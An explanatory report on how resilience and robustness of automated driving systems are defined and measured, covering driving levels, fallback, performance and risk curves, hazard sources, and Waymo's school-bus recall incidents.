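# Resilience of Autonomous Driving Systems to Road Hazards, and How It Differs from Robustness

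## Automated driving systems and what can go wrong on the road

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a road vehicle, without a human driver and within stated limits. Its resilience is its ability to detect a disturbance, adapt to it and recover while staying safe. Its robustness is the degree to which it keeps its performance under a stated set of disturbances, though engineers do not all distinguish the two terms in the same way. Both properties matter because no test programme contains every blocked lane, dirty camera and stretch of badly marked roadworks that a fleet of cars will meet on public roads in a year.

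Driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, and Tesla followed there in June with a small fleet that still had a safety driver in the passenger seat, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez's *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security firm AUTOCRYPT, describes the regulations as two parallel texts with the same technical requirements. One of them, UN Regulation 185, was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. Under the United Nations' notice (2026), it will be considered adopted unless objections arrive within six months.

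### One driving cycle

An ADS drives by repeating a short cycle many times a second. Suppose a car is moving down a city street at 50 kilometres an hour and a delivery van is parked ahead in its lane. In the classical design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe stage by stage, the cycle begins with the sensors. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings, while wheel encoders, inertial units and a satellite receiver track the car's own motion. A localization stage then combines these readings with a stored map, often a very detailed one, to work out the car's position and heading.

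Perception then detects and classifies the objects in view, marks where the car can drive, and estimates the position and speed of everything nearby. For the van, the right output is "large vehicle, speed zero". Prediction forecasts how other road users will move over the next several seconds. Here, it should forecast that the van will stay put and the cyclist behind it will probably swing out to pass. Planning uses this information to produce a trajectory, a path with a speed attached, which might take the car around the van or hold it back until the cyclist is clear. Control turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle repeats when the sensors deliver new data.

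Driverless cars have small margins for error. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a protective layer to simulated driverless cars, with a default lookahead of sixty frames, or three seconds. In one frame, a twentieth of a second, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 centimetres.

A mistake early in the cycle can also lead to errors in later stages, even when those stages process their input correctly. If perception mistakes the parked van for a vehicle waiting at a traffic light, prediction will forecast that the van is about to move off, and the planner will keep the car waiting behind it until the courier finishes the delivery.

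A system is modular when separate components do these jobs. Engineers like this arrangement because they can debug or replace one module without touching the rest. Any module may contain machine learning. The weak points lie between the modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the planner may receive delayed or simplified summaries that leave out information the sensors captured. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe another problem, known as the long tail. The number of possible traffic situations is effectively unlimited, so engineers can spend years writing rules for rare cases without covering them all.

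End-to-end systems are the response to both complaints. They use one trained model to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes an early example called CIL, which maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action, with no separate step for perceiving objects or predicting their motion.

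Few current systems are this simple. Guan and colleagues note that the term "end-to-end" now covers many models with considerable internal structure. UniAD, a widely studied research model, still detects objects, tracks them, maps the road and predicts motion, but its developers trained all of these parts to improve the final plan. On this account, an end-to-end system differs from a modular one in what its developers optimize, so a diagram of a car's software components will not show which kind it has. End-to-end systems also often keep a conventional last step. The models that Wang and colleagues work with produce a short series of waypoints and a desired speed, which a separate controller converts into brake, steering and throttle commands. Other software can therefore inspect the planned trajectory before the controller acts on it.

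Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that developers commonly train such a model in two phases. In the first, the model learns to copy competent human drivers. This helps it drive naturally in ordinary traffic but does little for rare situations, because the recordings contain few of them. The second phase uses reinforcement learning on difficult cases, both simulated and from the fleet, and rewards the model for outcomes such as wider safety margins. Guan and colleagues describe another weakness of copying. Once the model drifts away from what a human driver would have done, it enters situations that its training data hardly cover. It is more likely to make further errors there, and these can build up until the car leaves its route or crashes.

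Researchers disagree about whether end-to-end systems cope better with the unexpected. Nebot and Berrio Perez hold that models trained on data from very large fleets generalize better to new situations than modular systems do, because they have encountered many more such situations. Wang and colleagues stress that end-to-end systems lack explicit safety boundaries and logic that people can follow, and they cite tests in which such systems failed even in scenarios they had encountered in training. The disagreement arises partly because Nebot and Berrio Perez have commercial fleets in mind, while Wang and colleagues are considering experiments on research models in simulation. Guan and colleagues warn that progress in design is hard to interpret unless researchers test competing systems on the same benchmarks, and that caution seems right here. With either design, researchers still need to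 ask what happens when the model is wrong.

### Who must act when the system cannot go on

When a system fails in a car with a driver, the driver has to deal with it. The standard classification of driving automation reflects how far this remains true, in six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). ISO, the international standards body, and SAE International, an association of engineers, maintain it jointly under the title *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and SAE publishes an equivalent text as J3016.

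At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both, while a person drives and supervises. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can carry out nearly all of a trip, but it belongs here because the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the system performs the whole driving task and the taxonomy calls it an ADS. A person must still be ready to take over on request. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and then it may rely on the person to take over.

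From Level 4 upward, the automated driving system (ADS) itself must provide the fallback, which is what it does when it cannot continue the driving task normally. The taxonomy says fallback is needed when a failure, such as a dead radar, prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves the system's operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes it as when and where a feature is designed to function. The ODD can be as narrow as dense traffic on a motorway or as wide as a city centre, and an operator can widen it over time. Waymo did this in Austin, starting inside a fixed boundary and extending it as data on the system's performance came in. Level 5 systems have no such limits.

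Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves if there is an empty hard shoulder beside them. They are still not Level 4, because a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to safety whenever a failure or the limits of its ODD require it. To do so, it may need backup components that ordinary driving never uses. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a car loses its main electrical supply and completes its fallback on a backup source.

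However, the levels describe the role that the designers intended for each party, whether or not that party fulfils it in practice. At Level 4, for example, the system is responsible for the fallback, but the level does not indicate how well the system performs it.

A Level 4 fallback aims to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. (The new UN texts use the term "mitigated" risk condition.) In the taxonomy's city-centre example, the car switches on its hazard flashers, steers to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Real roads often make this harder. Under draft guidance for the UN rules, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, but no location is prescribed. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder,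 beyond the next motorway exit or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and its own capabilities. A standard from ISO (2024) classifies the manoeuvres that lead to the stop, but sets out test procedures only for the two simplest, a straight stop and an in-lane stop, neither of which takes the car to the shoulder.

A car can reach its minimal risk condition and still be stopped somewhere dangerous. While the UN text was being negotiated, SAE noted in *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) that the draft required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach the condition, but not when it reached it in an unsafe place. SAE also noted that the draft did not define an unsafe place. A regulator who counted only the reported failures would miss those stops.

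### Hazards and violations

Driving hazards are different from safety violations, though writers on the subject often conflate them. A driving hazard is a condition on the road, or a fault in the vehicle, that will lead to a safety violation unless the system responds. The van parked in the lane is a driving hazard, and a competent response will prevent a violation. A safety violation is the bad outcome itself, such as the car misjudging the van's rear corner and hitting it. It is also a violation if the car brakes in time but then blocks the lane permanently because its planner finds no acceptable way around, even though there is no collision.

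There is a trade-off between the two violations. Having the car brake whenever it is uncertain makes collisions less likely but leaves more cars stranded in traffic. Tuning the planner to squeeze past obstacles has the opposite effect. A safety measure that counts only collisions will therefore overrate an overly cautious system.

The word "hazard" has other uses. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers harm caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. In that narrower sense a parked van is not a hazard, because nothing in the car has broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, extends the analysis to systems that work as built but are inadequate for the scene in front of them, for instance because perception misreads it. The SAE and ISO taxonomy, by contrast, refers to hazards in the driving environment. Wang and colleagues name their hazards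 after the outcome: a "collision hazard", a "stop signal hazard" and a "stalling hazard". From here on, this report treats each of these as a safety violation that has occurred or is approaching, and the van or red light that leads to it as a condition the system has to respond to.

Separating these terms reveals a gap in the idea of fallback. The van meets neither of the taxonomy's two conditions for a fallback, because no component has failed and a delivery van on a city street is well within any urban ODD. Handling it is part of ordinary driving. But a system that has mistaken the van for queueing traffic is no longer driving competently, and it may not register a fault. A fallback helps only once something has detected the need for it, and the ISO standard on stopping manoeuvres expressly excludes methods of detection.

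The same difficulty can arise under the official definition. A regulation on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, contrasts such assistance with an ADS, which by definition can manage all situations "reasonably expected" within its ODD without further input from the driver. Designers and testers have to decide what to expect. They list disturbances, build the system to withstand them and check that it does, but the list is finite. How well the system withstands the disturbances its makers foresaw is therefore a separate question from what it does when it meets one they did not foresee.

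## What resilience and robustness mean

Engineers wrote about robustness for decades before many of them wrote about resilience. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia et al., 2021), a survey of research on teams of robots, counted papers by keyword in IEEE Xplore, a large engineering database. Papers on robustness rose from just under 5,000 in 2000 to over 17,000 in 2021, while papers on resilience rose from 150 to over 2,200. Writers in several fields gave the newer word different meanings, so two teams that report the "resilience" of a driverless car may have measured different things.

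### Where the definitions come from

One set of definitions comes from dependability research, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computer system. In a 2004 taxonomy, Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues defined robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. Laprie later defined resilience as "the persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes". By his definition, a car is resilient if people can still trust it after the roads, the traffic and its own software have changed.

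Resilience engineering grew out of the study of accidents in aviation, medicine and other fields where people and machines work together. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, described resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance, so as to "sustain required operations under both expected and unexpected conditions". David Woods, another founder, complained in a 2015 article that people used the word for four different things. The first is rebound, a return to normal after a shock, and the second is robustness. The third is what Woods called graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its limits, where a brittle system would collapse. The fourth is sustained adaptability, the capacity to keep adapting over years as conditions change. Woods warned against equating resilience with robustness, because hardening a system against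 known disturbances does not determine how it will behave near the limits of what its designers modelled.

Official texts are less consistent. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, takes its definition of robustness from the international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, which defines it as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events, or keep its functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. The allowance for degradation matters for a driverless car because the car can deliberately reduce its performance and still count as resilient.

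Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act does not clearly distinguish resilience from robustness. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved road vehicles, which come under separate EU law. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, object that the Act gives no method for measuring either property.

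The car industry has no standard for resilience, according to Mpidi Bita, Hovemann and Dumitrescu (2025) in *Resilience-By-Design*. They searched ISO's online database, found 70 entries for the word, and identified what nine relevant definitions had in common: resistance to a disruption, a controlled step down to limited operation, and recovery. From this they derived a definition for vehicles, the ability to "maintain its intended functionality and availability despite unexpected disruptive events". The wording omits recovery, although they call it the most important property of a resilient system. A car that is never disturbed would therefore satisfy the definition as well as one that is disturbed and recovers.

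### Where writers draw the line

Suppose mud splashes over the front camera of a driverless car. Whether its response counts as robustness or resilience depends on whom one reads.

Many writers treat robustness as one part of resilience. Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, combines robustness with redundancy, meaning spare capacity and backup systems, and resourcefulness, meaning flexible adaptation. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, list robustness alongside adaptability, survivability and recoverability. In the muddy car, image processing that copes with a half-covered lens would be robustness, a second camera would be redundancy, and slowing down to rely on lidar would be resourcefulness. This approach suits the way engineers divide up their work, and a car that is barely affected by the mud does have less to recover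 from. But the parts overlap, since Alexis's robustness includes absorbing crises in "unpredictable situations", which already covers some of what resourcefulness is meant to add. A single resilience score that includes robustness also cannot show whether a car recovered well or simply had little trouble.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, instead draw the boundary at the limits of the "design basis", the threats and events that engineers designed a system to handle. They count robustness and fault tolerance as resilience to events inside the design basis. Threats outside it are those that engineers knew about but dismissed as incredible, and those that nobody thought of. They judge that engineers often succeed inside the design basis, and that resilience beyond it is a "more formidable challenge".

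Prorok and colleagues also tie resilience to unknown, unmodelled disturbances, and support this with an argument about feedback control. In a simple linear feedback system, reducing the error at some frequencies increases it at others. They cite John Doyle and his collaborators for the general claim that any attempt to maximize robustness creates fragility somewhere else. For example, the best-designed networks survive random component failures but are very fragile to an attack on the right node. If this also holds for cars, designing a car to withstand more anticipated disturbances will not by itself prepare it for unanticipated ones.

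This view is appealing because it names the gap that a finite list of hazards leaves. Its weakness is that the classification depends on what the designers wrote in the requirements. If an engineer adds "mud on front camera" to them, the same response by the same car counts as robustness instead of resilience.

A boundary based on behaviour avoids that problem. Prorok and colleagues call a system robust if it withstands adverse conditions without structural change, and resilient if it transforms itself by reconfiguring, adapting or growing. Wang, Zhang and Li draw a similar line between robustness and adaptability. They compare robustness to having an immune system that fights off a virus, and adaptability to monitoring one's health and taking medicine. In their wireless example, a robust network already has redundant links running when a base station fails, so it keeps serving its users,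 while an adaptable network reroutes traffic after the failure. An engineer can apply this distinction by checking a log to see whether the muddy car switched to another configuration.

The rule is harder to apply to driving because a car changes its behaviour all the time, and slowing down for rain is ordinary competence. Prorok and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a *structural* change. Such a change is easy to recognise when a team of robots reassigns its members' jobs. It is less obvious in a single car, where what counts as structural depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

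Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, reject the contrast between resilience and robustness and treat adaptation as a kind of robustness. They describe three ways to maintain performance when the task or the environment changes. An invariant car drives the same way whatever the light, temperature or road surface. A responsive car slows when snow or leaves hide the road, but learns nothing for the next trip. An adaptive car learns from experience how wind-driven dust affects its braking, and drives differently the next time. They write that designers prefer invariance, other things being equal, because it takes no time, but that responsive and adaptive systems can cope with a wider range of changes. They mostly reserve "resilience" and "security" for deliberate attacks.

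This approach usefully concentrates on outcomes, which are what a passenger cares about. Their examples also show that robustness has little meaning without a specified measure of performance. They note that the invariant car may be robust in its delivery times and the responsive one in its safety. On an icy morning, keeping to schedule and staying safe can require opposite ways of driving. However, the approach doesn't capture how performance changes during a trip. Two cars may have the same average performance even if one did very badly for a moment and the other did somewhat badly throughout.

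The remaining view is that a resilient system stays useful, subject to a limit on how unsafe it may become. Bloomfield and colleagues come close to this view when they define the resilience of a *service* as its ability to adapt so that its functions continue as much as possible or recover as fast as possible. Their example is a fictional service that delivers packages in driverless vehicles. If a vehicle fails on the way and stops on the hard shoulder, it has achieved safety at the vehicle level, but the package has not arrived. The operator must try to restart the vehicle, send a replacement if that fails, and tell everyone involved where the stopped vehicle is to prevent a second accident. ARGUS, the protective layer for simulated cars, reflects a similar idea of resilience, since it is designed to prevent safety violations and keep the car driving well.

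It is better to judge a driving system on usefulness and safety together than on either alone, because a car that never leaves its depot is safe but not useful. This joint test requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the term "resilience" does not specify a limit.

### A working distinction

For driving, the most practical way to distinguish robustness from resilience is by what an engineer has to state and measure. The definitions in the first section therefore tie robustness to a stated set of disturbances, and resilience to detection, adaptation and safe recovery. The definition of robustness follows the ISO wording but adds that the "variety of circumstances" must be written down. The definition of resilience takes change and recovery from Prorok and colleagues, and the safety limit from the view of resilience as safe usefulness. It does not require the disturbance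 to be a surprise, so an engineer can decide whether a recovery counts without searching the design files to see if the disturbance was anticipated.

The definition includes detection because adaptation depends on it. Wang, Zhang and Li point out that a system that cannot observe a disturbance or its effects has no feedback to base a response on. The muddy car has to detect that its view has worsened before it can adapt.

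A car can have either property without the other. A robust car that isn't resilient might drive without error in all the fog and glare it was tested in, yet keep driving as if the road were empty when its camera is fully covered. A resilient car that isn't robust might falter in light drizzle but detect the problem each time, slow down and return to normal within seconds.

Resilience can be designed into a system as well as exercised on the road. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal et al., 2019) divides it into two aspects. Resilience by design means building a system to withstand a large set of quantifiable perturbations, which is close to what others call robustness. Resilience by reaction means responding at run time and recovering quickly after a failure. The paper considers three classes of perturbation: natural failures of hardware or software, malicious attacks, and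 unexpected inputs from the physical world or from people. A system that does not handle a perturbation may crash, hang or miss a deadline, and in a moving car a late response can do as much harm as a wrong one.

Bagchi and colleagues add that the two aspects are intertwined, because designers can build in the ability to react. This matters for an argument that Prorok and colleagues make about timing. They describe a system that chooses its actions *x* to maximize some objective *f*, given a description *φ* of the disturbance. The description can enter the problem at different times:

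- Before operation, engineers fix *φ* in advance and the system maximizes *f*(*x* | *φ*). Training a car on a fixed model of fog is an example.
- During operation, the system maximizes *f*(*x*, *φ*) over both quantities, so the car revises its estimate of the fog as it drives and plans accordingly.
- After operation, past actions are given and the task is to find the best *φ*. Engineers might, for instance, rebuild the fog model from the fleet's recordings.

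Prorok and colleagues conclude that work done before operation can never deal with a disturbance outside the model, because nobody has prepared for it. The reasoning is sound, but it rules out only a specific response to a hazard that no one has modelled. Designers can still install a monitor, a second controller and a procedure for stopping without knowing what will trigger them.

### Putting numbers on both

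To measure robustness, an engineer writes down a set of disturbances *D* and a performance score *P*(*d*) for the system under each disturbance *d*. Two summaries are common:

average robustness = Σ *w*(*d*) × *P*(*d*), summed over all *d* in *D*

worst-case robustness = the smallest *P*(*d*) for any *d* in *D*

Here *w*(*d*) is the weight given to each disturbance, such as how often it occurs, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a car scores 0.95 in rain, 0.95 at dusk, 0.90 in low sun and 0.40 with a covered camera. With equal weights, its average robustness is 0.80 and its worst-case robustness is 0.40. If the engineer leaves the covered camera out of *D*, the average rises to 0.93 and the worst case to 0.90, even though the car hasn't changed. A robustness score therefore can't be interpreted without its list of disturbances.

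Resilience needs a record over time. Researchers plot performance against the clock and look at the dip that follows a disturbance. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, collect the usual measures of that dip. Let *P*(*t*) be the actual performance at time *t*, and *P*₀(*t*) what it would have been without the disturbance. The depth of the drop is the gap between the expected level and the average level while performance is degraded. The duration of the degraded stage runs from the onset of the disturbance to the moment recovery begins, and the time to recover continues until recovery is complete. The lost area is the total shortfall, ∫ [*P*₀(*t*) − *P*(*t*)] d*t*. Finally, there is the ratio of the actual to the undisturbed area:

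ratio = ∫ *P*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *P*₀(*t*) d*t*

A ratio of 1 means that the disturbance cost nothing.

Suppose two driverless cars each make a ten-minute trip, and performance is measured as speed along the route as a share of normal speed. Car A drives normally for 60 seconds and then stalls for good, so its ratio of actual to normal performance over the 600 seconds is 60 ÷ 600, or 0.10. Car B drops to 30% of normal speed for 20 seconds and then immediately returns to normal speed. It completes the equivalent of 580 + (0.3 × 20) = 586 seconds of normal driving, a ratio of about 0.98.

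The choice of a 600-second window affects the result. Strzoda and colleagues instead integrate from the onset of the disturbance to full recovery, so Car B's window lasts only 20 seconds and its ratio falls to 0.30, while Car A's window never ends. A fixed window makes the cars comparable, but a long one inflates the score of any car that recovers quickly. Over an hour, Car B would score above 0.99. The lost area is less sensitive to the window, and for Car B it equals 14 seconds of normal driving in all three cases.

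The ratio also doesn't capture the shape of the dip. A third car, C, that drives the whole ten minutes at 2.3% below normal speed has the same ratio as Car B. Car C's passengers would not notice the slowdown, but Car B's might well. For this reason, Prorok and colleagues list measuring resilience as an open problem and call for measures with several dimensions.

Even the boundaries of the dip can be uncertain. Strzoda and colleagues trained four machine-learning models to label the stages in simulated wireless networks that had lost one or more base stations or access points. All four had F1 scores (which combine missed and false detections) above 97% for normal operation and the initial drop. For recovery, the best model scored only 74.3% and the worst 58.8%, mostly because the models labelled the start of recovery as part of the drop. Any report of a car's recovery time therefore has to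 define when recovery starts.

### Why the curve needs a safety limit

A more serious flaw appears if two more cars each reach a flooded stretch of road after 540 seconds. Car D stops at the water's edge and waits. Car E drives on at normal speed for another 50 seconds, and then the water sweeps it away.

| Car | What happens in 600 seconds | Drop | Time to recover | Driving lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
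| A | Normal for 60 s, then stalls for good | 100% | Never | 540 s | 0.10 |
| B | 30% of normal speed for 20 s | 70% | 20 s | 14 s | 0.98 |
| C | 2.3% below normal throughout | 2.3% | Never | 14 s | 0.98 |
| D | Normal for 540 s, then waits at the water's edge | 100% | Not within the window | 60 s | 0.90 |
| E | Normal for 590 s, then swept away | 100% | Never | 10 s | 0.98 |

Car E, whose passengers drowned, scores higher than the car that stopped. It even scores slightly higher than Car B, which performed poorly for only 20 seconds. A longer measurement window would eventually lower Car E's score, but only by including the minutes after the disaster. Car E's performance curve stayed flat at a perfect level while the car was making its fatal mistake.

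Wang, Zhang and Li add a minimum required level to the curve, below the intended level. They call a system survivable if it can recover from a level between the two, and recoverable if it can return from below the minimum. This distinction is useful for a car that has slowed down or stopped, but a minimum speed would not identify the problem with Car E, whose speed never fell until the end, and it would penalise Car D. The limit has to apply to safety, measured separately from progress. The general notation of Prorok and colleagues allows this, since their objective can include constraints and a survival threshold that the system must not cross.

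One way to track safety separately is to draw a curve of risk. Vogel and Langendörfer (2026), in *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS*, treat risk as a quantity that jumps after a disturbance and then decays. If it peaks at *r*₀ and decays exponentially at a rate *λ*, its level after time *t* is *r*₀e^(−*λt*), and the total exposure over time works out as

impact = *r*₀ ÷ *λ*

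Halving the peak therefore helps as much as doubling the speed of recovery. Vogel and Langendörfer suggest that anticipation mainly lowers the peak, while adaptation mainly speeds up recovery. On such a curve, Car E's risk would begin to rise as the car entered the water, long before its speed changed.

Their model is only illustrative, since they simulated an energy store with solar input and offer no empirical validation. The formula also assumes that the system returns to a safe state, which Car E never does. A brief, extreme danger can produce the same total exposure as a long, mild one, so a driverless car also needs a limit on peak danger.

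The performance curve is useful only for comparing drives that stay within a stated safety limit throughout. A drive that breaks the limit fails, however large the area under its curve. The safety measure is also needed to tell a good stop from a dangerous one, because a car that has reached a minimal risk condition looks the same on a graph of speed as a car that has stalled.

### Two attempts to compute both

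Few researchers have calculated robustness and resilience for the same system. Tjhay and colleagues calculated both for an AI agent that relieves overloaded lines in a small simulated power grid. They corrupted the measurements the agent received but not the grid itself, much as mud corrupts a camera image without changing the road. They used three kinds of corruption. The first was random, with missing or noisy readings that lasted half an hour on average. The other two imitated attackers. One changed the readings by up to 10% at every step to make the agent's best action look worse, and the other used reinforcement learning to choose when and how to attack.

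For robustness, they compared the agent's total reward with and without the corruption, counted how often its actions changed, and recorded how long the grid survived. For resilience, they tracked the reward over time, measuring how long it fell, how long it took to recover, and the area of the dip. In the robustness results, reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of normal under random errors and small nudges, but both fell below 30% under the learned attacker.

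The resilience figures are much harder to interpret. With the learned attacker, the average decline lasted 424 steps, compared with 476 under the small nudges, and declines were also less frequent. Judged by these numbers alone, the agent would seem to have coped better with the attack that wrecked it. This is probably because a simulated episode ends when the grid fails, which cuts the record short. The recovery time is also a problem, because Tjhay and colleagues measure it from the lowest reward to the highest reward that follows, whether or not the agent ever gets back to normal. As with Car E, measures of a dip can mislead when they leave out whether the system survived.

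Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Resilience Evaluation of Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, worked with a real automated car. It approached a traffic light from 160 metres away at 5 metres a second and tried to get through with little delay and little fuel. They compared two planning methods, one that repeatedly solved an optimization problem and one that computed a smooth speed profile from a formula. Both of their indicators use the same ratio:

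indicator = (value of the actual drive − value of a plain stop-and-go drive) ÷ (value of the planned drive − value of a plain stop-and-go drive)

A ratio of 1 means the car kept all of the benefit over ordinary driving that was expected from its plan. Liang and colleagues call this ratio robustness when the disturbance comes from inside the car, such as a slow actuator or a noisy sensor. They call it resilience when they add disturbances from outside the car, which they created by keeping the traffic light red for up to six seconds longer than the car's plan allowed for.

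Every published score was above 1, from 1.01 to 1.04 for robustness and from 1.03 to 1.08 for resilience. The car had done better than planned because it lagged behind the sharp accelerations in its plan and so saved fuel. Liang and colleagues define a higher resilience score as stronger resilience, but when they discuss the results they treat it as greater departure from the plan, and they read a rise from 1.03 to 1.07 under the longest delay as a sign that the formula-based method was performing poorly. The drive values printed beside the robustness scores reproduce those scores almost exactly, but the values beside the resilience scores give results between 0.99 and 1.03, not the published 1.03 to 1.08. The experiment covers four scenarios and the differences are small, so it is stronger evidence that the ratio can be computed on a real car than that either planner is more resilient.

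The two teams also distinguish resilience from robustness differently. Tjhay and colleagues apply both terms to the same disturbance and separate them by what they measure, either how much performance and behaviour change or how the dip in performance unfolds. Liang and colleagues use one measure for both and separate them by the source of the disturbance. A noisy sensor would test only robustness in the eco-driving experiment, but it tests both properties in the grid experiment. The same driverless car, driving the same way, could score well on "resilience" by one method and badly by the other.

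## The hazards met on public roads

A robustness score depends on a list of disturbances, and engineers usually start such a list by asking where hazards come from. The international standard ISO 26262 covers component faults, ISO 21448 covers the limits of a system that works as built, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. A driverless car also faces hazards from its surroundings, such as ice and broken traffic lights. The table shows which stage of the driving cycle typically goes wrong first for each source.

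| Origin | Example | Stage that typically goes wrong first |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A radar loses power | Sensing, or control if a brake fails |
| Limit of the design | The software misjudges what a stopped school bus requires | Perception, prediction or planning |
| Attack | Someone broadcasts a false satellite signal | Localization, though an intruder in the car's network could reach any stage |
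| Weather and road surface | Low sun blinds a camera; ice lengthens braking | Perception; control |
| Other road users | A child runs out between queued cars | Prediction |
| Road works and emergency scenes | Cones close a lane that the stored map shows as open | Perception or planning |
| Failed infrastructure | The traffic lights at a junction go dark | Perception or planning |

Carmakers have the most experience with component faults. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a malfunction by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. The last rating changes when nobody is at the wheel. A human driver might cope with a failed radar by watching the road, but a driverless car needs a second sensor or a way to stop without the radar.

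Attacks differ from faults because an attacker chooses when they happen. In the power-grid experiment described earlier, an attacker that had learned when to strike did far more damage than random errors. Engineers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 therefore assess what an attacker could reach and how much effort it would take, since a part's failure rate is little help in judging either.

A hazard can originate both outside the car and within it. Fog endangers only a car that cannot drive safely in fog, so ISO 21448 calls the fog a "triggering condition" and the weakness it exposes a "functional insufficiency". Most hazards from outside the car involve both, and engineers can usually change only the insufficiency. The failure can also occur at an unexpected stage. Waymo's recall over flooded lanes, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that detected the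 water and slowed but might not stop, so the error came after perception. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes another recall, which followed reports of cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about each scenario and whether the car behaves safely in it.

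- Area 1 holds known scenarios in which the car is safe.
- Area 2 holds known scenarios in which it is unsafe.
- Area 3 holds unknown scenarios in which it is unsafe.
- Area 4 holds unknown scenarios in which it is safe.

Developers shrink Area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) by improving the design or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), for example by keeping the cars off the road in snow. They shrink Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) by searching for such scenarios in simulation and on the road. Each one they find moves into Area 2, where they can work on it.

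Nobody can count the scenarios in Area 3, because listing them would make them known, so the best available evidence of the area's size is indirect. If a fleet drives millions of miles and new kinds of failure keep turning up at the same rate, the area is probably still large. A falling rate is encouraging, but only for the roads and software on which it was measured. The areas shift whenever developers change the software, and a scenario that the car handled safely last month can become unsafe without anybody noticing. The way Waymo's cars have handled American school buses is a well-documented example.

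### The school-bus cases

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing stop signals such as flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars did not always do so, and the company explained why in a filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

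A feature that had not caused this problem before became dangerous when engineers changed the predictions it relied on. No component had failed, and the school buses were behaving normally.

Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then carried on before the stop arm had retracted. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car coming from a side street stopped at a stationary school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to children getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged other similar incidents highly likely.

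Waymo decided on an urgent software fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. It filed the formal recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's recall report lists 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions, but *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email by NHTSA official Tanya Topka (2025), refers to 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district alone. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school.

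The fix did not end the incidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of one of them. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children on the other side of the road. The car sent remote assistance, the human staff who advise driverless vehicles, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the agent answered, and there was no collision.

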